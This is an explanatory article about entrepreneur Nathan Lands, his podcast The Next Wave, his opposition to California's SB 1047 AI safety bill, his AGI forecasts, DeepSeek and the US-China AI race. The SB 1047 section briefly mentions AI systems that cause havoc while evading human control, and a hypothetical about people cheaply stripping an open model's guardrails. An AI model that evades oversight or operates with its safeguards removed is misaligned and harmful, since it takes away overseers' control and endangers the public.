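# Nathan Lands on AGI hype and AI competition with China

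## Nathan Lands, Lore and The Next Wave

Nathan Lands is an American technology entrepreneur who founded Lore, which publishes a newsletter about artificial intelligence. In 2024 he began co-hosting The Next Wave, a podcast about AI for business people, with Matt Wolfe, who runs a website that catalogues AI tools. The software company HubSpot owns the show. Most of the show is about products and how to use them, but a few episodes cover politics: a California safety bill, the 2024 US election, and the rise of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Those episodes are the obvious place to look for Lands's views on AI policy and competition with China, though his business background and the show's audience are useful context.

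Much of the argument in this area is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though definitions vary. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could meet that definition and still fail at many intellectual tasks, so two people who give different dates for AGI may be using different definitions.

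The labels "techno-optimist" and "doomer" also come up constantly. A techno-optimist expects technological progress to do far more good than harm and generally wants it faster. "Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who thinks advanced AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Journalists sometimes use the word more broadly. TIME's technology correspondents, for example, also apply "AI doomers" to people who worry about mass economic displacement and disinformation.

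### Games, bitcoin and copyright

Lands came to technology through online games. HubSpot's *Meet Your New Chief AI Officer*, the announcement that launched the podcast, dates his involvement in virtual goods to 1999 and in cryptocurrency to 2011. In *Nathan Lands*, his profile on the start-up jobs site Wellfound, he says he helped create one of the leading guilds, or player teams, in the role-playing game EverQuest, and that money from virtual currencies let him travel around Asia in his early twenties. He also says he studied Mandarin and acted in television commercials in Taiwan, the only tie to the Chinese-speaking world he mentions in the profile.

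From 2008 to 2010, Lands was a founder and head of business development at GameStreamer, which distributed games online. Lands writes that he signed contracts with more than 50 game developers and a partnership with DotA, a popular modification of Warcraft III. He also sold the platform "white-label", so that another company could run the shop under its own brand. HubSpot says GameStreamer raised $10 million. me.sh's *Nathan Lands*, an undated biographical profile, gives the same figure, and neither cites a source.

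In 2010 he turned to gamification, the practice of adding points, badges and leaderboards to things that are not games, such as loyalty schemes or office software. The best-known product of his company, Gamify, Inc., was Gamification.org, a wiki about gamification that began as a side project. Volunteers translated it into more than 20 languages (or more than 14; his profile gives both numbers). Badgeville, a venture-backed company in the same field, bought it. Mergr's *Badgeville Acquires Gamification.org*, an entry in a database of company deals, dates the sale to 21 June 2012 and lists Gamify as the seller, which means that Badgeville bought the website, not the company.

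Lands also claims to have coined "gamify". He says the word had no Google results when he started and that he seeded it in the media, beginning at a private party during the E3 games fair in 2010. The me.sh profile repeats the claim as fact, but it can't be right. Dictionary.com's entry for *gamify* dates the first record of the verb to between 2000 and 2005. The game designer Richard Bartle remembered an older sense, turning something into an actual game, and cited a 2002 email as evidence in *Gamify* (Bartle, 2014). The noun also predates Lands's company. Merriam-Webster's *Gamification* dates its first known use to 2006, while World Wide Words found it in academic and specialist publications from 2005. Fuchs, Fizek and colleagues, in *Rethinking gamification*, report that it probably originated at Conundra, a British consultancy that the game designer Nick Pelling founded in 2003 and whose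 website used the term for adding game features to ordinary products.

His other claim, that he helped the word catch on, is more plausible. Fuchs and colleagues cite research that dates its widespread adoption to the second half of 2010, and World Wide Words reported a sudden burst of press use at the same time. That is consistent with a push at a trade fair in June, but the timing is the only evidence beyond his own account. He also wasn't alone in promoting games that year. The game designer Jane McGonigal gave a TED talk making a much grander case for what they could do for the world.

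His next company had three names. It began as QuickCoin, a bitcoin wallet that launched in June 2014 and worked through Facebook, so that people could send money to friends under their real names in two clicks. Lands writes that users sent more than $150,000 in the first ten days. The company then became Blockai, which applied the technology behind bitcoin to copyright. An artist uploaded an image, and the service recorded that person as its creator in a blockchain, a shared public ledger. On Twitter, artists could register an image just by using a hashtag. Imaging Resource's *Putting power in the hands of photographers* (2017) reported that Blockai became Binded in May 2017, with Lands as chief executive and his co-founder Oli Lalonde in charge of technology.

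American rights holders must register a work with the US Copyright Office before they can sue over it, so a ledger entry alone is of limited use in court. The image-protection company Pixsy (2019) stressed this requirement when it announced its purchase of Binded on 10 September 2019. Lands's profile advertises registration with the Copyright Office in one click and nine seconds, but Pixsy wrote that Binded was still working towards a connection with the office. Pixsy took over some 15,000 users and closed the platform at the end of that month. Silicon Republic named three venture funds among Binded's backers and reported that the terms of the sale were undisclosed, so it is not known whether those investors profited.

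Lands has moved from gamification to bitcoin, blockchain and then generative AI. He was in gamification before most of the technology press was, and two of his ventures found buyers, so it would be a bit unfair to say he has just followed whatever the press was excited about. The skills he lists on Wellfound are business development, public relations, marketing, design and Mandarin. He lists no work in AI research or public policy.

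### What Lore is

Lore seems not to have started as an AI company. The me.sh profile presents it as a venture to change storytelling by "empowering creators globally" and never mentions AI, which suggests that the profile predates the company's turn to AI. When HubSpot introduced Lands to its audience in 2024, it called Lore "an AI holding company" but named no companies that Lore owned. A software directory's entry, *Lore*, describes the company more plainly as a media company with a weekly newsletter on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Lore also gave away an ebook about generative AI in large companies, written in collaboration with Bojan Tunguz. The directory's description matches Lore's visible output.

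The newsletter is advertised as a way for working people to keep up to date. Aistro's *LORE*, another, gushing directory entry, lists its readers as founders, investors, executives and educators, and its subjects as AI developments, tools, ethics and uses in design, marketing or finance. One of the few drawbacks it lists is that Lore "focuses heavily on business applications". It puts Lore's community at more than 30,000 people. The techno-optimist label for Lands's audience comes from a third listing, which invites readers to join "35,000+ techno-optimists" as a sales pitch to people who look forward to AI. None of these listings reproduces an issue or quotes Lands, so they are weak evidence of what he told those readers about AI.

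The one trace of a view on AGI is on the website wechalet.cn, in what looks like Lore's own "about" text explaining the company's name and logo. The logo resembles an asterisk, which the writer links to the Greek goddess Athena and describes as a guiding light on the way to "the positive transition to artificial general intelligence". The writer assumed that AGI is coming and hoped it would go well, though the word "positive" leaves open that it might not. But the text doesn't carry Lands's name, and an explanation of a logo is weak evidence of anyone's considered opinion.

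### The podcast

HubSpot sells software for marketing, sales and customer service, and it pitched The Next Wave to the people who buy that software. The announcement promised business leaders "the Chief AI Officer they need" in 40 minutes or less every Tuesday, with help following the news, advice on using AI for growth, and examples of companies that had done so. The announcement also includes a rare statement about AI under Lands's own name, in which he called it more than a buzzword and "a transformative technology with the potential to revolutionize every aspect of your business". This is a quite limited answer to the charge that AI is hype, because it covers what companies can do with AI, does not mention AGI, and comes from a press release for his own show.

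For the first episode, the hosts interviewed Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, about the future of search, what AI means for content creators, and open versus closed models. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. People often loosely call such models open source. The developer of a closed model keeps those numbers private and sells access to the model. Openness came up in this first episode as a question about products and later became a political question on the show.

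HubSpot regularly uses *The Next Wave* for marketing. On HubSpot's page for the show, the description of an October 2025 episode opens with a link to a free "AI Tools Playbook", and the recording includes an early advertisement with the claim that most businesses use only a fifth of their data unless they have HubSpot. According to the show's Apple Podcasts listing, Lands hosted a July 2025 episode without Wolfe that came with a free guide to writing prompts. He and his guest, the designer Meng To, discussed why websites made with AI tend to look alike and how to get better ones out of "vibe coding", which means describing the software you want in ordinary language and letting the AI write it.

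That is fairly typical of the show. Episode 82, from October 2025, covered the week's news. Wolfe presented it with Maria Gharib, the head writer of the AI newsletter Mindstream. The programme notes divide it into 16 segments, nearly all about things a listener could try or expect to try soon, such as OpenAI's Atlas browser, memory in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, coding tools and a telephone host for restaurants. The only heading that points to a downside for society is the one on Amazon's automation reducing its need to hire, and that segment takes up about three and a half of the episode's roughly fifty minutes. When the presenters asked Microsoft's animated assistant for the most interesting AI news of the week, one of them stopped the answer because it was "getting into politics".

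One presenter in that episode offered a "more pessimistic take" on Atlas, saying that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and would probably fill the browser with advertisements, or take money from brands to have its assistant order their toilet paper. This is a reasonable worry, and one a customer would have. The presenters' optimism is also a customer's. They hardly argue that AI will turn out well for humanity; they assume that a new tool is worth having and show what it does. Lands was absent that day, so the remarks are evidence about the programme but not directly about him.

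The political episodes stand out from the rest. The earliest is episode 15, from July 2024, which HubSpot titled "SB 1047: The Bill That Could Hinder AI Progress", after a California bill that would have placed safety duties and liability on developers of the largest AI models. Episodes on the US election in November 2024 and on DeepSeek in February 2025 followed. Others may touch on policy in passing, but even a handful more would be a small part of a run that had passed a hundred episodes.

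Episode 2 of the show appeared on 16 April 2024, so accounts that date the show to 2023 are mistaken. HubSpot then released episodes almost exactly weekly until at least episode 102 on 25 March 2026, the latest that can be traced. Wolfe and Gharib handled the news in the autumn of 2025, but Lands had not left, since he hosted an episode on 12 November. It is unclear whether the show has continued since March 2026 or what Lands does now. His Wellfound profile still lists him as the founder of Lore, but it also still lists him as running Binded, seven years after Pixsy shut it down.

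HubSpot publishes transcripts of the episodes, but they lack punctuation and speakers' names and contain many errors (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, becomes "sam alt"). When the two hosts have a guest, a sentence in the transcript could be from any of the three. The episode descriptions don't reliably show Lands's views either, because they advertise the conversation as a whole. A title that calls a bill a threat to progress is HubSpot's wording, and only the recording can show how far Lands agreed.

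## The July 2024 episode against SB 1047, and open models

Lands opposed SB 1047. In September 2024, two months after the podcast's episode on the bill, he signed an *Open Letter* asking California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto it. He is listed as "Founder, Lore", fifteenth of 228 names. (The page gives the year as 2023, but that must be a mistake, because the bill dates from 2024.) The letter is only a few sentences long and offers little argument. The podcast's guest, Anjney Midha, made a much fuller case. He was a general partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and was campaigning against the bill.

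### What the bill required

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill with help from several advocacy groups. One of them was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, defended the bill in an August 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Calvin said it addressed three dangers: AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, severe cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that cause havoc on their own while evading human control.

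The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and cost more than $100 million. Calvin put the largest models whose size was publicly known at about 10²⁵ operations and expected the first models above the threshold in 2025. So the bill would not have applied to any model on the market when the episode came out.

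Wiener changed the bill substantially between the episode and the final vote. The June version required developers to certify before training that a model would not enable "hazardous capabilities". A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen developers, and lying to it could have led to a perjury charge. On 5 August Wiener told Lawfare, a legal publication, that he was "not wedded to" the agency, which the AI company Anthropic had proposed dropping. The bill that passed included neither the agency nor the perjury clause.

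The August version required the developer to write a safety plan, publish the results of its safety tests and undergo an annual audit. The plan had to explain how the developer would take "reasonable care" to prevent theft of the model, how it would shut down every copy under its control in an emergency, and what guardrails it would build in. A developer that broke these rules was liable if its model caused "critical harm" or somebody used the model to cause it, and the state's attorney general could seek a fine. Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill also protected employees who reported violations.

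The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to change how it behaves. Anyone who spent $10 million or more on fine-tuning a covered model took over responsibility for the result. Below that amount, the original developer remained responsible.

### Midha's arguments and the replies

HubSpot's notes for the episode of 16 July 2024 credit the arguments to Midha, and no statement in the episode can be traced to Lands. Midha (2024) made much the same case in his own words a month earlier, in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*.

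He had money at stake, because his firm, a16z, invests in AI start-ups, including Mistral, a French company he cited as an example of the benefits of open releases. A law that made such releases riskier could have cost the firm a lot. Calvin, who called a16z perhaps the bill's loudest opponent, wasn't neutral either, since he had helped write the bill, but these interests don't settle whether either man's arguments were right.

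Midha predicted that most start-ups would have to move to friendlier states or countries. Calvin replied that moving wouldn't help, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. To escape it, Meta would have had to move its headquarters and stop offering its models in the world's fifth-largest economy, all to avoid a compliance cost that Calvin estimated at a single-digit percentage of training costs. He conceded that some companies had kept products out of Europe because of regulation, but he thought those cases mostly involved privacy and antitrust law.

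Calvin seems right about the incentives of the companies the bill covered, but companies sometimes act before reading a law carefully. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of the AI start-up Nous Research, wrote in a message attached to the veto letter that his company had already begun moving its corporate offices out of the state.

Midha also called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would bend the rules to keep smaller rivals out. He asked whether the $100 million included salaries, data, failed training runs, or the cost of a base model that somebody else had built. Large companies have lawyers to argue over such definitions and start-ups mostly don't. This was a reasonable complaint in June, but by August the figure covered only computing power, which settles most of his questions. A company that spends $100 million on computing for one model can presumably afford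 to test it. Calvin added that Google and the trade association TechNet were lobbying against the bill, which would be odd if they expected to gain from it.

Midha's argument about falling costs is weaker. He said that a fixed threshold would soon catch small developers because computing keeps getting cheaper. That would be true of a threshold based only on the number of operations, but the bill covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. As prices fell, a training run of a given size would have fallen outside the bill. The bill was more likely to miss dangerous models that were cheap to train, and Calvin accepted that it would miss some.

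Midha's interviewer at a16z went further and claimed that the bill's parameters would have made an Apple G4 computer from the 1990s a national security threat. Midha called this "a great historical example", but the claim confuses a computer's speed with the total work it does. A G4 could perform roughly a billion operations a second, so it would need about three billion years to reach 10²⁶.

Another worry was that the bill would threaten America's lead. Midha said that adversarial countries weren't slowing down and that the bill amounted to "asymmetric warfare against ourselves". Calvin pointed out that some of the people who said this also wanted American companies to release their most powerful models openly, which would let China download them. He also noted that China regulates AI quite strictly at home. Wanting to protect America's lead is compatible with wanting open releases if you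 think that the world will use somebody's open models and that they had better be American. One of the episode's headings, on Chinese dominance in open models, suggests the conversation went in that direction. But a testing requirement that costs a few per cent of a training budget seems unlikely to determine whether America keeps its lead.

The two men's underlying disagreement was about whether the dangers were real. Midha thought it highly unlikely that models would go rogue and called such fears largely science fiction. He wanted the government to spend on defences against fraud, deepfakes and other misuse. Calvin replied that nobody could be confident either way, and that this favoured liability because developers would have to pay for a catastrophe only if their models caused one. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that the bill would still have costs if the risks turned out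 not to be real. Calvin compared these costs to house insurance, which is worth buying even though your house probably won't burn down.

### Why liability matters most for open weights

A company that keeps its model closed can watch how people use it, block an account, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. A company that releases the weights gives up all of these options. Anyone who has downloaded the model can train it to ignore its safeguards, sometimes very cheaply, and the company can't take the copies back. The company has to take all its precautions before release, and has to consider changes that strangers might make years later. A rule that holds the original developer responsible for modified versions is therefore a much bigger burden for open developers, even if the wording is the same for everyone.

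Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer". He compared the bill to making a car manufacturer pay for every accident caused by a driver who had modified the car. He also said developers would have to prove that nobody could misuse their models, which no developer could do.

Calvin answered with a hypothetical about Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. In it, Meta tests a future "Llama 7" and finds that it can easily discover unknown flaws in the software that runs critical infrastructure. Meta adds a guardrail and releases the weights, and somebody removes the guardrail for a small sum and causes a catastrophe. Calvin didn't think Meta should be able to disclaim all responsibility for something so foreseeable. He said that a carmaker can already be liable if its engine explodes when people misuse it and a reasonable safer design existed. He also argued that ordinary negligence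 law might well apply to AI developers without any new statute. The disclaimer in an open-source licence binds whoever accepts it, but not a third party whom the model harms.

The bill made one allowance for open models by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. Calvin complained that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had got this wrong in a letter against the bill, which the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi then cited. He also said that the bill would not have covered the largest Llama model of the time, which cost well under $100 million to train by the best estimates he had seen.

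The critics' better point was about future models. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, the policy researcher Dean Ball argued that the liability rules would make open releases of frontier models "challenging, if not impossible" as the frontier advanced. Brooks (2024), in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, warned of the effect on researchers and small businesses that rely on open models. Brooks ran public policy at Stability AI, which releases such models, so he had an interest too. But the concern is plausible, because a start-up that the bill never mentions could still suffer if Meta decided that releasing its next model was too risky.

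Calvin accepted that people raised this objection in good faith, but replied that the bill asked for reasonable care and did not make developers liable for every harm. That is a fair correction to Midha, but courts would eventually have decided what "reasonable" meant. Neil Chilson, who headed AI policy at the Abundance Institute and also signed the veto letter, feared that developers would copy one another's safety practices because that was the safest defence in court, and that better methods would be slow to appear.

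### Lands on open models and regulation

Lands's clearest position on open models is in the statement he signed against SB 1047. He and the other signatories wrote that the bill "would stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment and small business. They didn't explain how, but the liability problem is the most likely reason. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia who also signed, wrote that the open-source community relies on models that large organisations have trained, and that the bill would make it "far too risky" for those organisations to release the weights.

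After the opening episode with Aravind Srinivas, the podcast returned to open models often in its first months. In episode 10, the hosts and Matthew Berman, who runs a YouTube channel about AI, weighed the closed models of OpenAI and Google against open ones such as Llama and Mistral's Mixtral. Episode 12 included a debate about open models and national security, and in episode 14 Lands and Wolfe talked about the future of open-source AI. These conversations were about pros and cons, and the programme notes don't give Lands's own view. No statement by him about Llama or Meta's decision to release it can be found.

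Lands doesn't seem to have had anything against closed models. One reviewer on Apple Podcasts called him "such an OpenAI fanboy" and complained that he excused every mistake the company made. That is one listener's opinion, but it would be a surprising complaint about someone who objected to closed models on principle, since OpenAI was their best-known seller.

In the letter, Lands and the other signatories said they were "all for thoughtful regulation of AI" and wanted rules that were grounded in evidence, made AI concretely safer and promoted innovation. His stated position is therefore that he rejects this bill but accepts regulation in general. Signing committed him to little, though, because the letter doesn't name any law that would meet those criteria. The signatories also wanted quite different things. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor, asked the governor to regulate uses of AI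 and leave the release of models alone. Scott Brennan, a publisher, wanted less regulation in California generally. Lands could have agreed with either of them.

One heading in the notes to episode 12 may reflect his attitude to government: "Startup pivoted towards copyright, government unwilling to change". Lands is almost certainly the person talking, because his own company went from bitcoin payments to registering artists' copyright. If so, he had himself tried to build a product around a slow public office. That may well have made him wary of new ones, but this is a guess from one eight-word heading.

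There is no known statement by Lands about doomers, calls to pause AI or AI safety organisations. The closest is a second-hand account from the same Apple reviewer, who wrote that on 11 June 2024 Lands asked what qualified a former OpenAI board member, who had spoken out about the firing of Sam Altman, to be on the board at all. Going by the show's weekly schedule, that was the episode with Berman. Even if the reviewer remembered correctly, doubting one critic's credentials is very different from dismissing the case for AI safety. Midha dismissed much of that case, but he was speaking for himself.

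### The veto and SB 53

The legislature passed the bill on 29 August 2024, according to Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser and had warned of serious harm to open-source AI. Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, quoted in Strange Loop Canon's *AI bill vetoed, what's next*, he objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. This is close to Midha's argument that the state should regulate uses. But Newsom also agreed with Wiener, writing that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

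Ball thought the bill was too big. He pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that the public had argued almost entirely about liability and had barely noticed other major provisions, such as the one requiring data centres to check who their customers were. Yet he told Lawfare that transparency about safety plans was a good idea for the industry.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept much of that idea. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out the liability for catastrophic harm that had caused most of the opposition to SB 1047, so developers who release model weights take on no new liability under it for how others use them, although ordinary negligence law still applies. Wiener later discussed on Lawfare's podcast what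 he had learned from SB 1047's defeat.

Ball supported SB 53. Wiblin reports that, between the two bills, Ball had been impressed by the new abilities of "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. So a person could oppose SB 1047 in 2024 and back its successor a year later without much inconsistency. No statement by Lands about SB 53 can be found, so it is unknown whether he backed it.

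## AGI timelines and China, from the 2024 election to DeepSeek

On 26 November 2024, three weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, Lands and Wolfe released an episode that HubSpot titled *What Donald Trump Means for AI in 2025*. According to The Next Wave's programme notes, they opened by promising that the episode wouldn't become political, then discussed shrinking the government within the first five minutes and using AI to expose corruption in public spending soon after. They also discussed whether AI regulation favours big companies over start-ups, as Midha had complained about SB 1047, and how regulation might affect America's competitive edge.

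They then spent about a quarter of an hour on AGI. One heading in the notes reads "AGI expected around 2025-2027, training slowing", with no name attached. Another gives Sam Altman's date as 2025. The notes also link to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had suggested that month that AI of roughly this kind might arrive in 2026 or 2027. The range in the heading may just combine the two executives' dates, so it isn't safe to treat it as Lands's own forecast.

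"Training slowing" probably refers to a worry from that autumn that making models bigger was bringing smaller and smaller gains. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in September 2024, offered a way around this because it gave better answers when it spent more computing power on each question. The hosts also discussed the idea that AGI would lead to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. The usual argument is that a machine as good as its designers could help design a better one. It is unknown whether Lands found this convincing.

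### "A kind of basic AGI"

Lands was much clearer in early 2025. He and Wolfe made their forecasts for the year in The Next Wave's *AI Predictions That Will Completely Change Life in 2025*. A written version, *AI predictions that will completely change marketing — and life — in 2025*, then appeared on HubSpot's blog under Lands's name alone. In it, he noted that Altman had hinted at AGI that year and added that "by my definition, Pro mode already qualifies as a kind of basic AGI". Pro mode, a setting for people who paid OpenAI $200 a month, let o1 work longer on hard questions.

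So he thought that a basic version of AGI had already arrived, though his claim depends heavily on the qualifiers "kind of" and "basic". He never gave his definition of AGI, but it must have been looser than the usual ones. Pro mode was good at hard problems in mathematics and code, but it couldn't do most people's jobs. In the same article, Lands predicted that by the end of 2025 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) would be able to research a market and come back with slides. An AI that could do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a person would already have been able to do this junior analyst's work.

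He also predicted that once models combined fast responses with deep reasoning, most people would call that AGI. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, did roughly this by choosing whether to answer each question at once or reason first. Most people did not call it AGI, and many called it a disappointment.

Lands seems to have been sincere about AGI. He was paying for Pro mode and building games with AI, and he described what he was seeing as "a complete phase change". But the article is partly an advertisement. It offers a free guide to AI agents several times and warns marketers that the window for getting ahead is "closing fast". Readers who believe that AGI is more or less here have a better reason to download the guide, and nobody was going to challenge his definition of AGI in an article like this.

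Some of the forecasts Lands put dates on did well. He expected OpenAI to launch a larger base model like Orion and xAI to launch Grok 3, and both companies did so in February 2025. Neither guess was daring, since Elon Musk had already promised Grok 3. His forecast about agents was better. In July 2025 OpenAI released an agent that could research a subject on the web and turn the results into slides, though that doesn't show it could find "the best strategy" for a market, as Lands hoped. He also thought hand-typed emails would be rare within two or three years, meaning by the end of 2027 at the latest.

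His forecast that reasoning models would approach "99.9% accuracy in the next year" did worse. He was right that reliability separates an interesting demonstration from a tool you would trust with important work. An agent that has to complete 100 steps in a row without an error will finish about 37% of the time if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and about 90% of the time if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time. But Lands didn't say what task the models would be 99.9% accurate at, and the number doesn't mean much without one.

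The forecast was wrong, at least on factual questions. At the end of 2025, the leading models still sometimes made up answers, so anyone using them for important work had to check the output.

Lands also expected OpenAI to be "even further ahead of the competition" by the end of 2025, but that didn't happen. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both released that November, matched or beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. Lands may have had doubts before then. In a September 2025 conversation, a speaker, most likely Lands, named both OpenAI and Anthropic as the leaders.

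### GPT-5 and talk of an AI winter

That conversation took place on stage at HubSpot's Inbound conference in San Francisco, a few weeks after GPT-5 launched. Lands's guest was Matan Grinberg, a co-founder of Factory, which sells coding agents to large companies. The conversation is the best record of what Lands thought about AI hype. HubSpot's transcript doesn't label the speakers, but Lands was the only host, and he identifies himself at one point by mentioning an earlier live episode with Wolfe.

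Lands himself brought up the backlash from people who said that AI had been overhyped, had hit a wall and was headed for another "AI winter", a period in which interest and funding dry up. He disagreed, saying that GPT-5 was "pretty impressive", a great step forward though not a revolutionary one, and that the models kept getting better. He was slightly less enthusiastic than in January, when he spoke of a "phase change", but still optimistic about AI's progress.

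He explained the backlash by saying that "most people can't recognize how much better the models are getting". He had come to this view when o1 came out. He thought o1 was huge because developers could now make a model smarter by giving it more computing power while it worked on an answer, but other people told him that it took longer and that the answer was only slightly better.

Grinberg compared this to judging how much biology someone knows. A person who knows little about the subject can tell a high-school biology student from a college one in a few seconds, but might need a couple of minutes to tell an undergraduate from a doctoral student, and a long time to tell a postdoctoral researcher from a professor. Similarly, he said, GPT-4 and GPT-5 can both write a simple sorting program, and only people with very large or specialised problems will notice which is better.

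This account is plausible, but it would also be convenient to believe if progress really had slowed, because an improvement that users can't see looks much like no improvement. Testing the models on harder problems can distinguish the two, and later results favour Lands. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to well over 10% by the end of that year. Few people using a chatbot for everyday tasks such as writing emails would have noticed that improvement.

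The two men also discussed an MIT study that found that 95% of companies' AI projects failed, which some people had taken as proof of hype. Grinberg blamed the way companies measured success. He said software development is like a pipe, and widening one part doesn't let more water through. A company that generates code faster still has to plan, test and review it, and the extra code can slow those stages down. Lands said the study had made him think of Factory, because Factory works closely with large companies to get a good business result. He seems to have seen the failures as a problem with how companies used AI, and so as an opening for firms that could help them. Grinberg, who runs such a firm, agreed.

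No later statement by Lands about when AGI will arrive can be found.

### DeepSeek R1 and the Jevons paradox

In his January article, Lands also expected the best AI to become more expensive. OpenAI's finance chief had talked about subscriptions at $2,000 a month, and Lands foresaw a big gap between average users and "power users with money". This gap reminded him of multiboxing in EverQuest, where a player gained an advantage by running several accounts at once. He wondered whether people would start doing the same with AI accounts.

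On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as o1 and that anyone could download for free. According to Seifried's *DeepSeek* (2025), word then spread that the company had trained its models for $5.6 million on only 2,048 chips, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day.

The $5.6 million figure covers only the main training run of V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1. DeepSeek ran 2,048 chips for 57 days, or about 2.8 million chip-hours, and assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The figure leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1. Peter Zemsky, a professor of strategy quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *What Comes After DeepSeek*, thought it was worth being sceptical about the cost. He said it mattered so much because access to huge numbers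 of Nvidia's chips had been the key advantage in AI, and a method that needed far fewer of them could upset the whole industry.

Lands and Wolfe devoted their 4 February episode of The Next Wave, *Is Deepseek Worth the Hype?* (2025), to the question. According to the episode notes, they began with the model's biases, then speculated about "AI usage claims", which probably means how many chips DeepSeek had really used. They also saw a mismatch between the hype and the reality. They spent about ten minutes trying out R1. They ran a version on a local computer, hit limits when they tried to design a game with it, and gave it a logic problem that seems to have sent it into an endless loop.

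These were sensible things to try, but we can't learn much about R1 from them. A couple of failures could be bad luck, and the notes don't include a rival model's results on the same problems. The full R1 is also much too large for an ordinary home computer, so anyone running it locally was probably using one of the smaller, weaker models DeepSeek released alongside it.

Lands's own view of DeepSeek could not be found. Six days later, Martina Bretous interviewed him for The Hustle Daily Show's *Battle of the LLMs* (2025) about whether it was as disruptive as people thought, but the programme's description gives none of his answers. No statement by him could be found from the previous week's episode either, which was about Stargate, the plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres.

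DeepSeek seemed to weaken the case for Stargate, since spending $500 billion on computing makes little sense if a good model needs hardly any. The hosts discussed a common answer, the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power was worth using for more things.

Total spending is the price of a query times the number of queries. Suppose people make a million queries a day at one cent each, for a total of $10,000. If the price falls tenfold and use rises twentyfold, they make 20 million queries at a tenth of a cent each and spend $20,000, twice as much. If the price fell because each query needs a tenth of the computing, demand for computing also doubles. But if use rises only fivefold, spending halves to $5,000. Spending rises only when use grows by a larger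 factor than the price falls, which isn't guaranteed.

Demand for AI kept growing. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2025 was $57.0 billion, 62% more than a year earlier. Investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 because they expected cheap AI to need fewer chips were wrong. Falling prices didn't necessarily cause the growth, because companies were also buying chips to train bigger models.

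It also doesn't show that the buyers will earn their money back. Lands took up that question in a 12 November 2025 episode about AI infrastructure, but his answer can't be found. HubSpot advertised the episode by asking whether a "compute bubble" was coming.

### Whether America has to race

Lands is also not known to have said why America should lead in AI, or whether China would win if America slowed down. The show's description of the election episode only treats America's "competitive edge" as something regulation might affect. However, a former guest on the show has attacked the usual argument for racing.

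Members of the Trump administration have put that argument bluntly. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played a clip of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that China was "trailing substantially" and that America should keep its lead. In another clip, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The host, Ryan Hass, said that the administration often cites the race as its reason for wanting more energy production and less regulation of AI companies.

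This is a good reason against regulation only if America is ahead, the rules would slow it down enough to matter, China would carry on regardless, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of hurrying. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who once ran the electronics company HTC's business in China and appeared on the show in July 2024, denies that China would carry on and win. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he called the idea "complete BS" and one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries.

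In The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, said it was hard to call the AI competition between the United States and China a race because the two countries want different things from AI. The programme contrasts America's "AGI fixation" with China's interest in everyday uses and in robots that could make up for a shortage of workers. If China is mostly trying to put AI into factories, it wouldn't win a race to AGI just because America slowed down.

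The best reply to Graylin is that China doesn't need to race to overtake. A model that a company builds to write software can also find weaknesses in other people's software, whatever the company intended. Chinese firms may not share their government's priorities. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is AGI. A government that cares mostly about factories today could also change its mind quickly if it saw that it was about to take the lead.

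How much this matters depends on the size of the gap. Bessent called it substantial, but R1 roughly matched o1 only about four months after OpenAI first released o1. If the gap is still about four months, and America stopped for six months while China kept up its pace, China would end up about two months ahead. Comparing released models probably understates America's lead, though, because its companies have models they haven't released. When R1 came out, OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3.

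But China might not keep up its pace. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, and they can train their models partly on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. A developer that learns from the leader will slow down somewhat when the leader does. Graylin therefore seems right that China wouldn't automatically win, and a short delay for testing probably wouldn't set America back much. A long pause by America alone is harder to defend, because nobody knows how much Chinese progress depends on American progress.

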